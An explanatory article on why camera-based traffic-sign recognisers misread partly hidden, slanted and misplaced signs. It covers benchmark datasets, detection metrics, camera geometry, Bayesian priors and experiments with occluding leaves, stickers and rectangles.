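# Why camera systems misread hidden, slanted and misplaced street signs

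## How sign recognisers work and what clean training images leave out

Traffic-sign recognition uses a camera and software to find and identify road signs. Carmakers began selling it around 2008, at first only for round speed-limit signs. Today it provides the speed limit shown on the dashboard. Intelligent speed assistance, which works out the limit and warns the driver or limits the car's speed, also uses it, as does the planning software in self-driving cars.

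Sign-recognition software has scored above 99 per cent on researchers' test pictures since 2011, but it does worse on the road. Carmakers admit this to their customers, and the weak points listed in Volvo Cars' *Limitations of Road Sign Information* include rotated and damaged signs, signs on bends, and signs that are obscured or poorly positioned. The gap comes partly from how the software works and partly from how researchers collected the pictures.

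### From camera frame to dashboard

A recogniser is the system that finds a sign in a camera image and identifies it. Its detector draws a box around each sign in the full street image, and its classifier assigns a sign type to the picture inside each box. Some designs do both jobs in a single network. *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) separates them, arguing that a single network is faster but less accurate.

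Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe a complete recogniser, Edge-TSR, which runs on a small computer on the dashboard. Its camera delivers 30 frames a second. On every third frame, a detector draws a box around anything that looks like a sign, whatever its type, and the software discards boxes too small to read. A tracker links each remaining box to boxes from earlier frames, so the system treats the sign as one object while the car approaches. The software then widens the box by a fifth on each side, cuts out the image inside it, scales it to a fixed size and passes it to a classifier. The classifier gives each of 41 sign types a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. It chooses the type with the highest score and uses that score as its confidence. Edge-TSR discards candidates whose confidence is below a threshold of 0.5.

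A single frame can be unreliable because of blur or a passing lorry. Edge-TSR therefore keeps the last five predictions for each tracked sign and chooses the most common label. Once a label has appeared often enough with a high enough average confidence, the system locks it and changes it only if another label has clearly higher confidence. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, voting and locking raised the share of correctly labelled signs from 64.75 to 75.33 per cent. The method suits cases where a branch crosses the sign for a few frames, but it helps much less when the branch covers the sign during the whole approach, because all five predictions then come from obstructed views.

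Before showing a speed limit on the dashboard, the system still has to decide whether the sign applies to the car's road, lane and vehicle type. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chipmaker Qualcomm that combines a camera with lidar, a laser scanner. After tracking the signs, it estimates how much of each one is hidden, in steps of 25 per cent, and whether it is readable, unreadable or seen from behind. It then uses a map to drop signs away from the car's drivable area, such as those on a parallel frontage road. It also drops signs facing the other way and signs more than 100 metres off, a distance that leaves about 3.3 seconds to react at 108 km/h. A final classifier checks whether the sign's content, such as a limit for one lane, fits the car's path.

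Maps can also supply the speed limit when the camera cannot see the sign. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) describes an early speed-sign system that detected and recognised about 90 per cent of signs, with less than one false sign in 150 minutes. Its designers were already adding speed limits from navigation maps for when another vehicle blocks the view.

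### Counting right and wrong answers

For a classifier, accuracy is the share of pictures that it labels correctly. A detector needs more than one number, because it can overlook signs and can also report things that are not signs. Suppose a set of street images contains five signs, and the detector draws six boxes. In order of confidence:

| Confidence | What the box contains | Precision so far | Recall so far |
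|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | sign | 100% | 20% |
| 0.90 | sign | 100% | 40% |
| 0.70 | advertisement | 67% | 40% |
| 0.60 | sign | 75% | 60% |
| 0.40 | reflection in a window | 60% | 60% |
| 0.35 | half-hidden sign | 67% | 80% |

The fifth sign is behind a van, and the system draws no box around it. With the threshold at 0.5, the system reports the top four boxes. Three of them are signs, so precision, the share of reports that are right, is 75 per cent. Recall, the share of signs that the system reports, is three out of five, or 60 per cent. If the threshold is lowered to 0.3, the system also reports the half-hidden sign, which raises recall to 80 per cent, but it reports the reflection too, so precision falls to 67 per cent. A carmaker that wants few false alarms will set the threshold high, and the half-hidden sign will then be among the first that the system misses.

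Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it covers all thresholds. Each sign found here adds a fifth to recall, so average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) ÷ 5, or about 0.68. The zero is for the sign behind the van. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this figure over all sign types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. The tester also has to decide when a box is in the right place. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) divides the area that the drawn box and the true box share by the area that the two cover together, and accepts anything above 0.5. The label "mAP@50" refers to that rule.

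A model's confidence is a score it attaches to its own answer, not the probability that the answer is right. A classifier's scores must add up to 1 across the sign types in its training data, so even a picture that is mostly leaves produces a best answer, unless the designers have added a "none of these" class or allowed abstention, where the model gives no answer when too little of the sign is visible.

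### How the standard datasets came about

The near-perfect scores come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, recorded about ten hours of daytime video on German roads at 25 frames a second, and labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 types. They then dropped every sign with fewer than 30 images, or less than 1.2 seconds in view, and every type with fewer than nine signs. From each remaining sign they kept 30 evenly spaced images, so that signs passed at low speed would not dominate the dataset. That left 51,840 images in 43 types, each cropped closely around the sign with a margin of about 10 per cent.

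These choices were sensible for a contest between classifiers, but they had side effects. If a parked lorry hides a sign until the last second, the image sequence is short, so the rule on length will tend to remove it. Cropping leaves the detector nothing to do, because a person has already found and centred the sign.

In the final of the 2011 competition, a committee of convolutional neural networks (networks that learn visual features from raw pixels) labelled 99.46 per cent of the test images correctly. Human volunteers averaged 98.84 per cent, and the best reached 99.22. The top entry on the leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik, which ran the contest, later reached 99.71. The results are historically important because they showed that networks could match people at naming a sign in a neatly cropped image.

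The winner's score is weak evidence of how well a recogniser would work on the street. The 12,630 test images show only 421 physical signs, at 30 images each, and a single overexposed sign caused more than 15 per cent of the winner's errors. A few of its other errors came from reflections and graffiti, and two more came from crops in which the sign was off-centre, which a real detector can also produce. The set includes partly hidden signs, but Stallkamp and colleagues reported scores by sign type and image size, not by how much of the sign was visible. Magnussen, Le and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of the Inadequacies in Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* that similarity between training and test images inflates the result further. They cite a recogniser that scored 98.2 per cent on German signs and 95 per cent on Italian ones.

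In *Traffic-Sign Detection and Classification in the Wild*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2016) rejected the German data as unrepresentative of real tasks, because a sign often fills less than 1 per cent of an ordinary street image. They replaced it with Tsinghua-Tencent 100K (TT100K), a set of 100,000 images from street-view panoramas of five Chinese cities. About 10,000 of the images contain signs, with some 30,000 signs in all. The team cut off the top and bottom quarters of every panorama, where they expected few signs. Hidden signs were more likely to be kept than in the German data, because when a branch or blur spoiled one shot, the annotators could identify the sign from shots taken about ten metres before and after. The team ignored every type of sign with fewer than 100 examples, which left 45 types, although they released annotations with more types in 2021. They added examples of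 the less common remaining types by pasting artificial signs, rotated by at most 20 degrees, into street scenes, so none of the added signs leans further than that. Their network reached a recall of 91 per cent with an accuracy of 88 per cent, well short of the German scores.

The Mapillary dataset is more varied still. Ertler and colleagues drew it from a platform where volunteers upload street photographs, and it covers 313 sign types from six continents. But its images were also selected, and annotators rejected those taken from unusual viewpoints or too blurred or overexposed for training. They added missing boxes only for signs whose shorter side exceeded 10 pixels. They marked a sign "ambiguous" if it was too small, too poor in quality or too heavily hidden to classify, as were 85,122 of the 257,543 boxes, a third of the total. The main mAP score leaves out signs without a class label,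 so the best baseline result of 83.4 per cent does not reflect them. Nobody can mark an answer right or wrong without knowing what the sign was, but drivers still have to obey signs that are partly hidden.

Lazar and colleagues also argue for filtering heavily hidden signs out of their detection scores, so that the scores measure the model and not the signs' visibility. They report that their system misses 0.49 per cent of signs over more than 2,500 hours of driving data. On a smaller set, chosen for difficult conditions including rapid changes of viewpoint and frequent occlusion, their detector had a recall of 73 per cent on single frames. The two figures come from different tests, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of occlusion, but quoting the 0.49 per cent figure alone could mislead readers.

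Mishra and colleagues came closer to measuring how image selection affects a score. They took three existing recognisers that reached between 90 and 94.5 per cent mAP@50 on a set of Indian night-time images, and ran them on video that included the raw recordings from which those images came. The scores fell to between 60.5 and 70.5 per cent. The image set left out frames with severe glare or motion blur, whereas the video test used every frame. The drop of 20 to 30 points shows how much a high score can depend on which frames are kept, but it doesn't estimate the effect of occlusion, because frames were discarded for glare and blur, not for signs hidden by branches or vans. One of the four videos also came from elsewhere and showed unfamiliar signs, which may account for some of the drop.

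All this makes GTSRB a clean benchmark, meaning that most of its test signs are fully visible, roughly head-on and correctly placed. The other two datasets are also cleaner than real street scenes. The difference between a model's training images and the images it processes in use is called distribution shift. A larger dataset does not remove this difference by itself. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-1M, a dataset of over a million images, but still warns that high benchmark accuracy may not carry over to the road.

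### Hidden, slanted and misplaced signs

Occlusion occurs when something between a sign and the camera covers part or all of the sign. For example, if a lime branch hangs across the right half of a 30 sign in June, the camera captures only the "3" and some leaves.

Oblique placement means that the camera sees the face of the sign at a slant. The viewing angle, which measures this slant, is the angle between the direction the sign faces and the line from the sign to the camera. It is zero when the camera sees the sign head-on. A turned sign has rotated about its post, as when a lorry's mirror catches a no-entry sign and swings it away from the traffic it is meant for. A leaning sign tilts sideways, forwards or backwards, and a bent sign has a plate that is no longer flat. An undamaged, correctly mounted sign can also have a large viewing angle on a bend or in the last metres before the car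 passes it. In each case the sign's shape changes in the image. A round sign becomes an ellipse, as Magnussen and colleagues note, and the digits on it deform.

With a placement error, the picture may be flawless, but someone has put up, left or moved the sign so that its position or direction gives the wrong message. For example, if a road crew finishes its work and leaves a temporary 40 sign behind, every passing camera reads "40" even though the limit no longer applies. Sometimes one knock makes a sign hard to read and also misplaces it. A no-entry sign that has turned away from its own street may now face the traffic in the next one.

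The car can make three kinds of error. It can miss a sign, misread it, such as by showing 80 for a 30, or correctly read a sign that does not apply, such as a limit meant for the slip road beside a motorway. Hidden and slanted signs mostly cause misses and misreadings, while misplaced signs cause correct readings that do not apply.

The usual measures do not detect that last failure. A missed sign lowers recall, and in a test that separates sign types, a misread sign counts as both a false report of the wrong type and a miss of the right one. But a forgotten 40 sign, correctly read, counts as a success in GTSRB, TT100K and the Mapillary dataset, because their class labels record what a sign shows and not whom it applies to. Mapillary's "dummy" mark, for things that only look like signs, such as stickers on cars, comes closest to an exception. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Road Infrastructure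 Perception for Autonomous Driving*, say that sign recognition requires, among other things, matching signs to lanes and reasoning about rules, and they find current benchmarks weak on such relations. Even the relevance checks of Lazar and colleagues would probably accept the forgotten sign, since it stands beside the right road and faces the right traffic.

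## How hiding and turning a sign remove the information a recogniser needs

A camera records a distant sign as a small patch of pixels. Turning the sign makes the patch narrower, and an obstruction such as leaves or a van hides part of it. Some of the resulting errors are unavoidable because the image no longer contains enough information to identify the sign. Others come from the way neural networks learn.

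### Width in pixels and time to read

The pinhole model treats a camera lens as a single point through which all the light passes. It gives the approximate width of a sign in the image:

width in pixels ≈ f × W × cos(viewing angle) ÷ Z

Here W is the sign's width, Z is its distance ahead of the camera, and f is the focal length in pixels. f equals the number of pixels across the image divided by twice the tangent of half the field of view. *Integrated Design and Reproducible Feasibility Analysis of a Four-Wheel Rover* (2026) uses the same formula, without the angle, for a small robot's camera. At 50 feet, a 12-inch feature is 71 pixels wide in the full image, which is 4,608 pixels across, but only 30 pixels wide after software shrinks the image to 1,920. The calculation of f should therefore use the width of the image that reaches the network.

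A camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view has an f of about 1,660 pixels. A sign 0.6 metres wide, seen head-on, is 20 pixels wide at 50 metres. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees, whose cosine is one half, the sign isn't that wide until the car is 25 metres away. Turning a sign about its post doesn't change its height in the image, so at 25 metres and this angle a round sign appears as an ellipse 20 pixels wide and 40 tall.

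Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the sign stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, and the recogniser needs the sign to be at least 20 pixels wide. The sign leaves the frame when it is about 5 metres ahead. The recogniser can read it only from the moment it appears 20 pixels wide until it leaves the frame.

| Viewing angle | Share of full width | 20 pixels wide at | Reading time |
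|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 50 m | 3.2 s |
| 30° | 87% | 43 m | 2.7 s |
| 45° | 71% | 35 m | 2.2 s |
| 60° | 50% | 25 m | 1.4 s |
| 75° | 26% | 13 m | 0.6 s |

Under the Delaware Administrative Code's *Orientation* section, signs should face traffic at right angles, but crews should turn a sign slightly away from the road if reflections make it hard to read. A turn of five degrees reduces the sign's apparent width by less than 1 per cent. Past 60 degrees, the width falls quickly.

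An obstruction can shorten the reading time just as much. If a van hides the sign until the car is 15 metres away, about 0.7 seconds remain. A van parked half on the pavement, with its side 1.8 metres from the camera's path, would block the view until about that point even with its front 6 metres short of the sign. The dashboard system Edge-TSR searches ten frames a second for signs, so it would have about 32 frames of the unobstructed head-on sign, 14 of the turned one and seven of the one behind the van.

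Whether seven looks are enough depends on how long the reader needs to recognise the sign. *Traffic Sign Timely Visual Recognizability Evaluation Based on 3D Measurable Point Clouds* (2017) describes a test for human drivers that also works for cameras. It compares the longest unbroken stretch of lane from which a sign is recognisable with the distance a vehicle covers in the time needed to read it. At 50 km/h, a reader that takes one second needs 13.9 metres of clear view, but the van leaves only 9.8 metres.

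These times depend on several simplifications. The 20-pixel threshold is only illustrative and is probably too low for reading digits. *Detection of the Group of Traffic Signs with Central Slice Theorem* (2019) tested an older method on real signs of 20 by 20 pixels. The five thin lines on the end-of-limit signs had blurred into one, and people had trouble identifying some of the images. With a threshold of 40 pixels, the head-on sign would be readable for 1.4 seconds and the sign at 60 degrees for 0.5 seconds.

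The table also holds the viewing angle constant, but on a real approach the angle changes. If a sign has turned 60 degrees away from the road, the angle grows as the car gets closer, and the camera sees the plate edge-on just as the plate leaves the frame. The sign is at least 20 pixels wide for only 0.7 seconds, between about 18 and 7 metres away. A sign turned 60 degrees towards the road becomes easier to see on the approach and is at least that wide for 1.7 seconds. The same knock from a lorry can therefore shorten this time by more or less than the table suggests, depending on which way it turns the sign.

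A longer lens helps with turned signs but makes it harder to catch signs that come into view late, unless the car also has a wide camera. *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon, 2025) models a General Motors camera with a 25-degree field of view and an image 2,048 pixels wide. This camera would show a 0.62-metre sign 32 pixels wide from 93 metres away. But the sign in the example above would leave its narrow view 13.6 metres ahead of the car, so if a van hid the sign until 15 metres, it would be in view for only a tenth of a second.

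The formula also leaves out blur. A roadside sign moves sideways across the image faster as the car approaches. In the example, it moves at 28 pixels per second from 50 metres away and 308 from 15 metres. An exposure of a hundredth of a second smears the nearer view by three pixels, which is tolerable on a sign 66 pixels wide. Higher speeds and the longer exposures needed at night make the blur worse. For *Traffic Sign Characteristics for Machine Vision Safety Benefits*, Kassing, Gibbons and colleagues (2024) drove a car with cameras along highways in Virginia and North Carolina. They concluded that systems not designed for high-speed capture will struggle with roadside signs at highway speeds. They used consumer action cameras, so carmakers' own cameras may do better. They also found that heavy traffic often blocked the view of roadside signs, but blocked signs above the road much less often.

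### Why the place of the cover matters more than its area

Suppose leaves cover the left half of the first digit on a 30 sign. The camera records two bulges, one above the other, followed by a 0. An 8 has almost the same right half as a 3, so the sign could equally be an 80. The leaves hide the left half, where the 3 is open and the 8 is closed.

On a round 0.6-metre sign with digits 14 centimetres wide and 25 tall, those leaves hide about 6 per cent of the face. Leaves covering the whole of the 0 would hide 12 per cent, but in a country where every limit ends in 0, they would remove no information about the limit. Covered area is therefore a poor measure of how much information a recogniser has lost. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a cover rising from the bottom edge of one UK sign leaves the text visible until only about 30 per cent of the sign shows, while a block of equal area placed at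 random can cover any part, including the text.

Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. Biederman (1987) showed 48 volunteers line drawings of objects for a tenth of a second. They named complex objects correctly almost 90 per cent of the time, even when up to two thirds of the parts were missing and only the three or four largest remained. Yet deleting lines at the places that define the parts' shapes could make an object unidentifiable. *Identification of everyday objects on the basis of fragmented outline versions* describes an unpublished experiment in which Biederman and a colleague compared deleting corners with deleting the middles of lines. When 65 per cent of the outline was gone, people made more errors if the missing pieces included the corners.

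Lanthier, Risko and colleagues (2009) tested something closer to the sign problem by removing equal numbers of pixels from single letters, either at the corners and junctions or in the middle of strokes. Volunteers took 465 milliseconds to name an intact letter, 476 when the middles were missing and 483 when the corners were. When the letters were on screen for only 50 milliseconds, the error rate was 0.7 per cent with the middles missing and 1.8 per cent with the corners missing. The effect was reliable, but it was small because enough of each letter usually remained to tell it from the others.

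A 3 and an 8 have no sharp corners to tell them apart. *Features for Identification of Uppercase and Lowercase Letters* showed readers different areas of letters and found that the ends of lines mattered most. The study didn't test digits, but line ends also distinguish a 3, which has them on its left side, from an 8, which has none.

A small extra loss can also make a recognisable picture unrecognisable. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes an experiment in which researchers kept cropping or coarsening a photograph until more than half of their volunteers failed to name the object. Between the last recognisable image and the next smaller or coarser one, the share of people who named the object correctly fell by 71 percentage points on average. The drop was 14 points for the computer-vision programs of the time, but the researchers had chosen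 the images based on where people failed, so a program may have equally sharp limits on other images.

### What is left to prior knowledge

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what a reader can still conclude about the half-covered sign. Let x be the part that remains visible:

P(30 | x) ÷ P(80 | x) = [P(x | 30) ÷ P(x | 80)] × [P(30) ÷ P(80)]

The left side is the odds that the sign is a 30 and not an 80, given what the camera sees. The first bracket is the probability of that view if the sign is a 30, divided by its probability if the sign is an 80. The last bracket is the odds before the camera sees the sign. If the visible strokes fit a 3 and an 8 equally well, the first bracket equals 1 and the picture doesn't change the odds.

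When a picture of a sign fits 30 and 80 equally well, the best guess depends on how common each sign is in that place. On a town street where 30 signs are 19 times as common as 80 signs, the probability of a 30 is 95 per cent, so the best guess is 30. On a country road with four 80 signs for every 30, that probability is 20 per cent, so the best guess is 80. These guesses will still be wrong for one in 20 such signs in town and one in five in the country. Statisticians call this remaining error the Bayes error, and no recogniser with the same information can do better on average.

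The most probable answer isn't always the safest. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) points out that reading a 20 sign as a 70, a frequent mistake of the networks it tested, could lead a car to speed up dangerously, while confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing does less harm. If showing 80 when the sign is really a 30 does ten times as much harm as the reverse, answering 80 on the country road has an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and answering 30 has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The safer answer is therefore 30, even though it will be wrong four times out of five.

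People depend on prior knowledge for the same reason. *Dynamic representation of partially occluded objects in primate prefrontal and visual cortex* explains that the image of a partly hidden object often fits several interpretations, so the brain must use the scene, the obstruction and past experience to interpret it. When Lanthier and colleagues put their damaged letters into four-letter words and left them on screen, missing corners no longer made reading harder than missing middles did, probably because the word helped readers fill in the letters. Missing corners again made reading harder when the words appeared for only 50 milliseconds.

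People need some time to use such knowledge. *Beyond core object recognition* measured brain activity and found that information about an object's identity first appeared after 79 milliseconds when the object was fully visible and after 123 milliseconds when 60 per cent was hidden. It attributes the delay to signals that circulate within the visual system. The delay is tiny compared with the seconds a driver has to read a sign. A driver also remembers passing the edge of the village, but a classifier that receives only a closely cropped picture lacks that information. Another part of the recogniser, such as a map or a record of the previous limit, has to supply it.

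Classifiers learn a kind of prior odds from how often each sign type appears in their training pictures. If a developer trains one on equal numbers of 30 and 80 signs, it should ideally score the half-covered sign 0.5 for each. Those scores are correct for the training set but badly wrong for the town street, where the two signs are not equally common.

Voting over frames helps little when a branch covers the sign throughout. By Bayes' rule, seven independent frames that each favour 30 over 80 by two to one multiply the odds of 30 by 128. But if the branch hides the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8 in every frame, all seven frames leave the odds unchanged.

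The position of the branch determines which of these cases applies. As the car approaches, an object in front of the sign appears to slide outwards across it. In the example above, a twig 2 metres in front of the sign shifts by about 31 centimetres, half the sign's width, as the car moves from 50 to 15 metres away, so different frames show different parts of the sign. A twig half a metre in front shifts by only 7 centimetres, and dirt on the plate doesn't shift at all.

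### What learning adds to these limits

The limits described so far would apply even to a perfect recogniser. Real recognisers also fail on pictures that contain plenty of information, partly because they react to changes that no person would notice.

Moving an object slightly within an image can change a network's answer. Most sign recognisers use convolution, in which the network slides the same small filter over the whole image. Engineers long assumed that small shifts would not affect the answer, because a filter that responds to the top of a 3 should find it anywhere. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested this on 1,000 photographs of everyday objects and six trained networks. They moved or enlarged each picture by one pixel and checked whether the network's first choice changed. For three common designs,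 it changed in 5 to 14 per cent of ordinary crops. The figure reached almost 30 per cent when the picture was small and surrounded by black. They applied the same kind of shift to every picture rather than searching, as an attacker would, for the worst one.

The cause is that a network usually discards some of its filters' results to save computing. It may keep every second result in each direction, for example, and it repeats this at several depths. Suppose a filter responds only when the end of a stroke is exactly at its centre. If the network keeps only the even-numbered positions, it detects a stroke end at pixel 40 but misses it if it moves to pixel 41. One of the networks tested reduces its input 60-fold in each direction by the last layer, so its design guarantees an unchanged answer for only one shift in 3,600.

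Signal engineers deal with this by blurring a signal before thinning it out, and networks can do the same. This only partly solves the problem, because networks also discard weak responses. Azulay and Weiss give the example of a single bright point, blurred and thinned in two positions one step apart. One position gives the values 4 and 4, and the other gives 1, 6 and 1. Both sets add up to 8, but a unit that ignores anything below 5 gives 0 for the first and 6 for the second. In their tests, networks with blurring still changed their answer about 15 per cent of the time on small pictures. Removing the thinning step made a network fully stable, but they thought this required too much computation for large images. It may be more practical for cropped signs, which are small.

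Newer models are steadier, but small shifts can still change their output. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model, by moving the edge of the crop as if the camera had turned slightly. A random one-pixel shift changed the model's label for 2.4 per cent of images, and about 6.5 per cent of images had at least one such shift that changed the label. Noticeable changes in the model's internal description of the image were much more common, which matters when other software uses that description. A network designed to resist shifts, presented in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), handled realistic shifts better than standard models of similar size.

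None of these experiments used traffic signs, so the percentages are not error rates for sign recognisers. The conditions resemble those on the road, though, because a detector rarely draws its box around exactly the same pixels twice and a distant sign looks small. These errors tend to come and go from frame to frame, so voting over several frames should remove many of them. A sign visible for only 0.7 seconds provides fewer frames for the vote.

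Rotation is a harder problem because a convolutional network reuses each filter at every position but not at every angle. A filter tuned to an upright stroke responds weakly when the sign leans, and turning a sign about its post squeezes curves into shapes that the filter may not fit either. Unless designers build the network to handle rotation, it has to learn tilted and squeezed digits from examples.

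Developers supply such examples by adding altered copies of the training pictures, a method called augmentation. Azulay and Weiss found that this works mainly within the range of alterations used. Their networks had all trained on randomly shifted crops, but their answers were stable only for pictures that resembled typical training photographs. For unusual pictures, the chance that a one-pixel shift would change the answer approached 30 per cent. Photographers tend to centre a dog's face and fill the frame with it, so the networks had learned to handle small shifts of large, centred dogs. Similarly, a recogniser trained on signs rotated by up to 20 degrees, like the artificial ones in the Chinese TT100K dataset, may have learned little about signs rotated by 60 degrees.

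Training also doesn't push a network to learn more clues than it needs. If the left edge of the first digit separates 30 from 80 in every training picture, a network can reach a perfect score by relying on that edge alone. When a leaf covers the edge, the network then can't use other clues, even one in plain view, such as a plate below that repeats the limit. Training on partly covered signs would force it to learn alternatives, but the standard datasets contain few such signs. *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025) reports that a model trained only on fully visible signs performed poorly on covered ones.

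The model's confidence may not reveal any of this. A classifier usually works out a raw score for each sign type, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total. Raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 for three types give the leading type a confidence of 98 per cent. Scores of 2, −2 and −3 give the same confidence, because the result depends only on the gaps between scores. A clear sign that strongly matches one type can therefore get the same confidence as a patch of leaves that matches every type badly, but one less badly than the others.

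Confidence still carries some information. Azulay and Weiss found that when one network was more confident about a picture, other networks tended to be more stable on it, although similarity to the training pictures was a better predictor of stability. The danger is greatest with signs unlike any in training. A network that has never seen half a 3 has not been trained to divide its confidence between 30 and 80.

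### Errors that better training could remove

Whether training could prevent an error depends on what the camera recorded. A sign that leans sideways keeps all its strokes and nearly all its pixels, so a recogniser that fails on it has not learned to read tilted signs. A sign seen at 60 degrees from 15 metres away is 33 pixels wide and 66 tall. In a sharp image, that is probably enough to tell a 3 from an 8, so better training should also prevent most failures there.

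When a sign spans 20 pixels or fewer, the cause of a misreading is harder to identify because blur may have merged the strokes that distinguish one digit from another. Sharper lenses, shorter exposures and more pixels can prevent that loss. Training cannot restore detail that the camera never captured, whether it was lost to blur or hidden behind a lorry for the whole approach.

The half-covered 30 belongs with these cases if the leaves never uncover the part of the digit that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. More training pictures can teach the network what a half-covered 3 looks like, and a map can make a correct guess more likely, but neither can reveal the hidden part. Training can, however, prevent the network from reporting 80 with 98 per cent confidence when nobody could have read the sign. A network that has learned from such signs can give 30 and 80 similar scores, and the car can then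 look for other evidence or show no limit.

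## Experiments with partly hidden signs

Researchers test recognisers on partly hidden signs either by photographing signs covered by branches or vans, or by placing artificial covers over pictures of visible signs. Photographs of covered signs are closer to what a car's camera records on the road, but artificial covers let researchers hide an exact amount of the same sign and compare the results. Hiding part of a sign causes errors in both kinds of test, but the number of errors differs.

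### Street photographs

For *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, a team in Bishkek and Tashkent had volunteers photograph fully visible and partly covered signs in city streets. The team collected 5,746 pictures of 26 sign types and trained several networks on different mixtures of pictures.

| Signs in the training pictures | Network | Signs in the test | Accuracy |
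|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | YOLO11x | Visible | 95% |
| Visible | YOLO11x | Covered | 64% |
| Visible | EfficientNetB0 | Covered | 56% |
| Visible | ResNet | Covered | 52% |
| Visible, with shapes pasted on | YOLO11x and the team's own network | Covered | 55–82% |
| Visible and covered | The team's own network | Mix not stated | 96% |
| Visible and covered | VGG16 | Mix not stated | 99% |

YOLO11x, a ready-made network, was trained on visible signs alone. It then got 5 per cent of visible signs wrong and 36 per cent of covered ones. Errors were most common when more than 50 to 60 per cent of the sign was covered.

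The cover may not explain the whole gap. Three sign types made up more than half of the volunteers' pictures, and one type had a single visible example, so the team kept only 12 types and added pictures from a public dataset. YOLO11x trained on 11,000 visible signs, almost twice the number of pictures the volunteers took, so many of them must have come from the public dataset or been altered copies. If the visible test signs also came from the public dataset and the covered ones came from the volunteers, the two groups differed in cameras and streets as well as in whether branches hid the signs.

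Only one of the 12 sign types is a speed limit, a 40, so the networks never had to tell a half-covered 30 from an 80, the confusion that matters most for a car's speed. Some of the tests may also have been very small. EfficientNetB0 scored 56.25 per cent and ResNet 52.08 per cent, which would match 27 and 25 right answers out of 48. No smaller shared test set would produce both scores. With 48 pictures, the margin of error on each score is about 14 percentage points either way.

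The results of 96 and 99 per cent are harder to interpret because the team doesn't give the share of covered signs in that test. If the network that scored 96 per cent read every visible sign correctly, it read 92 per cent of the covered signs if they made up half the test, but only 60 per cent if they made up a tenth. The lower figure would be worse than YOLO11x's result without any covered signs in its training. The team also doesn't explain how it divided the photographs, so pictures of the same physical sign may have appeared in both training and testing. Training on real covered signs probably helps, but these figures don't show how much.

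### Stickers on German signs

An earlier experiment controlled more closely how the signs were covered. In *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (2022), Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues trained 11 classifiers on the German benchmark GTSRB. They then pasted ordinary-looking stickers onto pictures of five sign types, adjusting each sticker's brightness, contrast and blur to match the photograph.

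Up to five stickers in random places, covering as much as 20 per cent of the sign, barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when a program tried 100 positions for each sticker and kept the most damaging one. On the 30 sign, the chosen stickers hid the 3. On the sign for children crossing, two or three stickers over the figures in the middle brought accuracy close to zero.

The team then printed the most damaging arrangements, stuck them on real signs and drove towards them from 50 metres away with a phone filming from the dashboard. The classifiers recognised the 30 sign in 98 per cent of frames when it was clean and in less than 1 per cent when it had stickers on it. Recognition of the give-way sign fell from 100 to 3 per cent. Recognition of the stop sign stayed at 100 per cent, probably because its shape and word are unlike anything else in the German data. The team also tested a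 printed patch with a striking pattern designed to deceive networks. The patch covered 24 per cent of the sign, compared with 18 per cent for the stickers, but it left the main features visible, and accuracy stayed above 99 per cent on every sign.

Since a program chose the harmful positions, the collapse doesn't predict what ordinary vandalism or leaves will do. The random stickers are a better guide, and they suggest that most small covers are harmless. But a sticker stays where someone put it, so if one happens to cover the 3, cars with these classifiers will misread that sign every day, even if their average error rate is low.

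A second network may not help much either. When Bayzidi and colleagues used one network to choose sticker positions and tested those positions on all 11 networks, average accuracy was between 30 and 53 per cent, depending on which network they had used to choose the positions. Different networks therefore often relied on the same parts of a sign.

### Rectangles over catalogue images

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, can describe a sign in words without special training on signs. For *Beyond Accuracy*, a team in Japan and Vietnam tested one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on pictures of 30 UK signs. They covered part of each picture with a plain rectangle, leaving 80, 70, 50, 30, 20 or 10 per cent visible. They made two versions at each level, one covered from the bottom edge up and the other with the rectangle in a random place. With the uncovered originals,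 this gave 390 pictures. GPT-4o described each picture three times under each of four sets of instructions, giving 4,680 answers.

The model gave slightly better answers when asked to reason step by step than when given a plain request. Answers were worst at every level of visibility when three copies of the model split the work, with one handling the image, one handling text and symbols, and one combining their reports.

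Answers worsened gradually as a cover rose from the bottom of the sign, but with random blocks they worsened steeply between full and half visibility. The researchers attribute the difference to the rising cover leaving the text and symbols visible for longer.

Random placement probably adds to the damage because the block often covers the centre of the picture. Suppose the block has the same proportions as the picture and lies entirely inside it. A block with a fifth of the picture's area is 45 per cent as wide and as tall as the picture, and it covers the exact centre in about 65 per cent of random positions. A block with a quarter of the area is half as wide and half as tall, so it always covers the centre. A cover rising from the bottom doesn't reach the centre until it hides half of the picture.

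Random stickers of similar total area did little harm in the German experiment. At least two factors probably explain the difference. Several small stickers leave parts of the sign visible between them, while one block hides a whole region. The German classifiers had also been trained on the sign types in their test, and GPT-4o had not.

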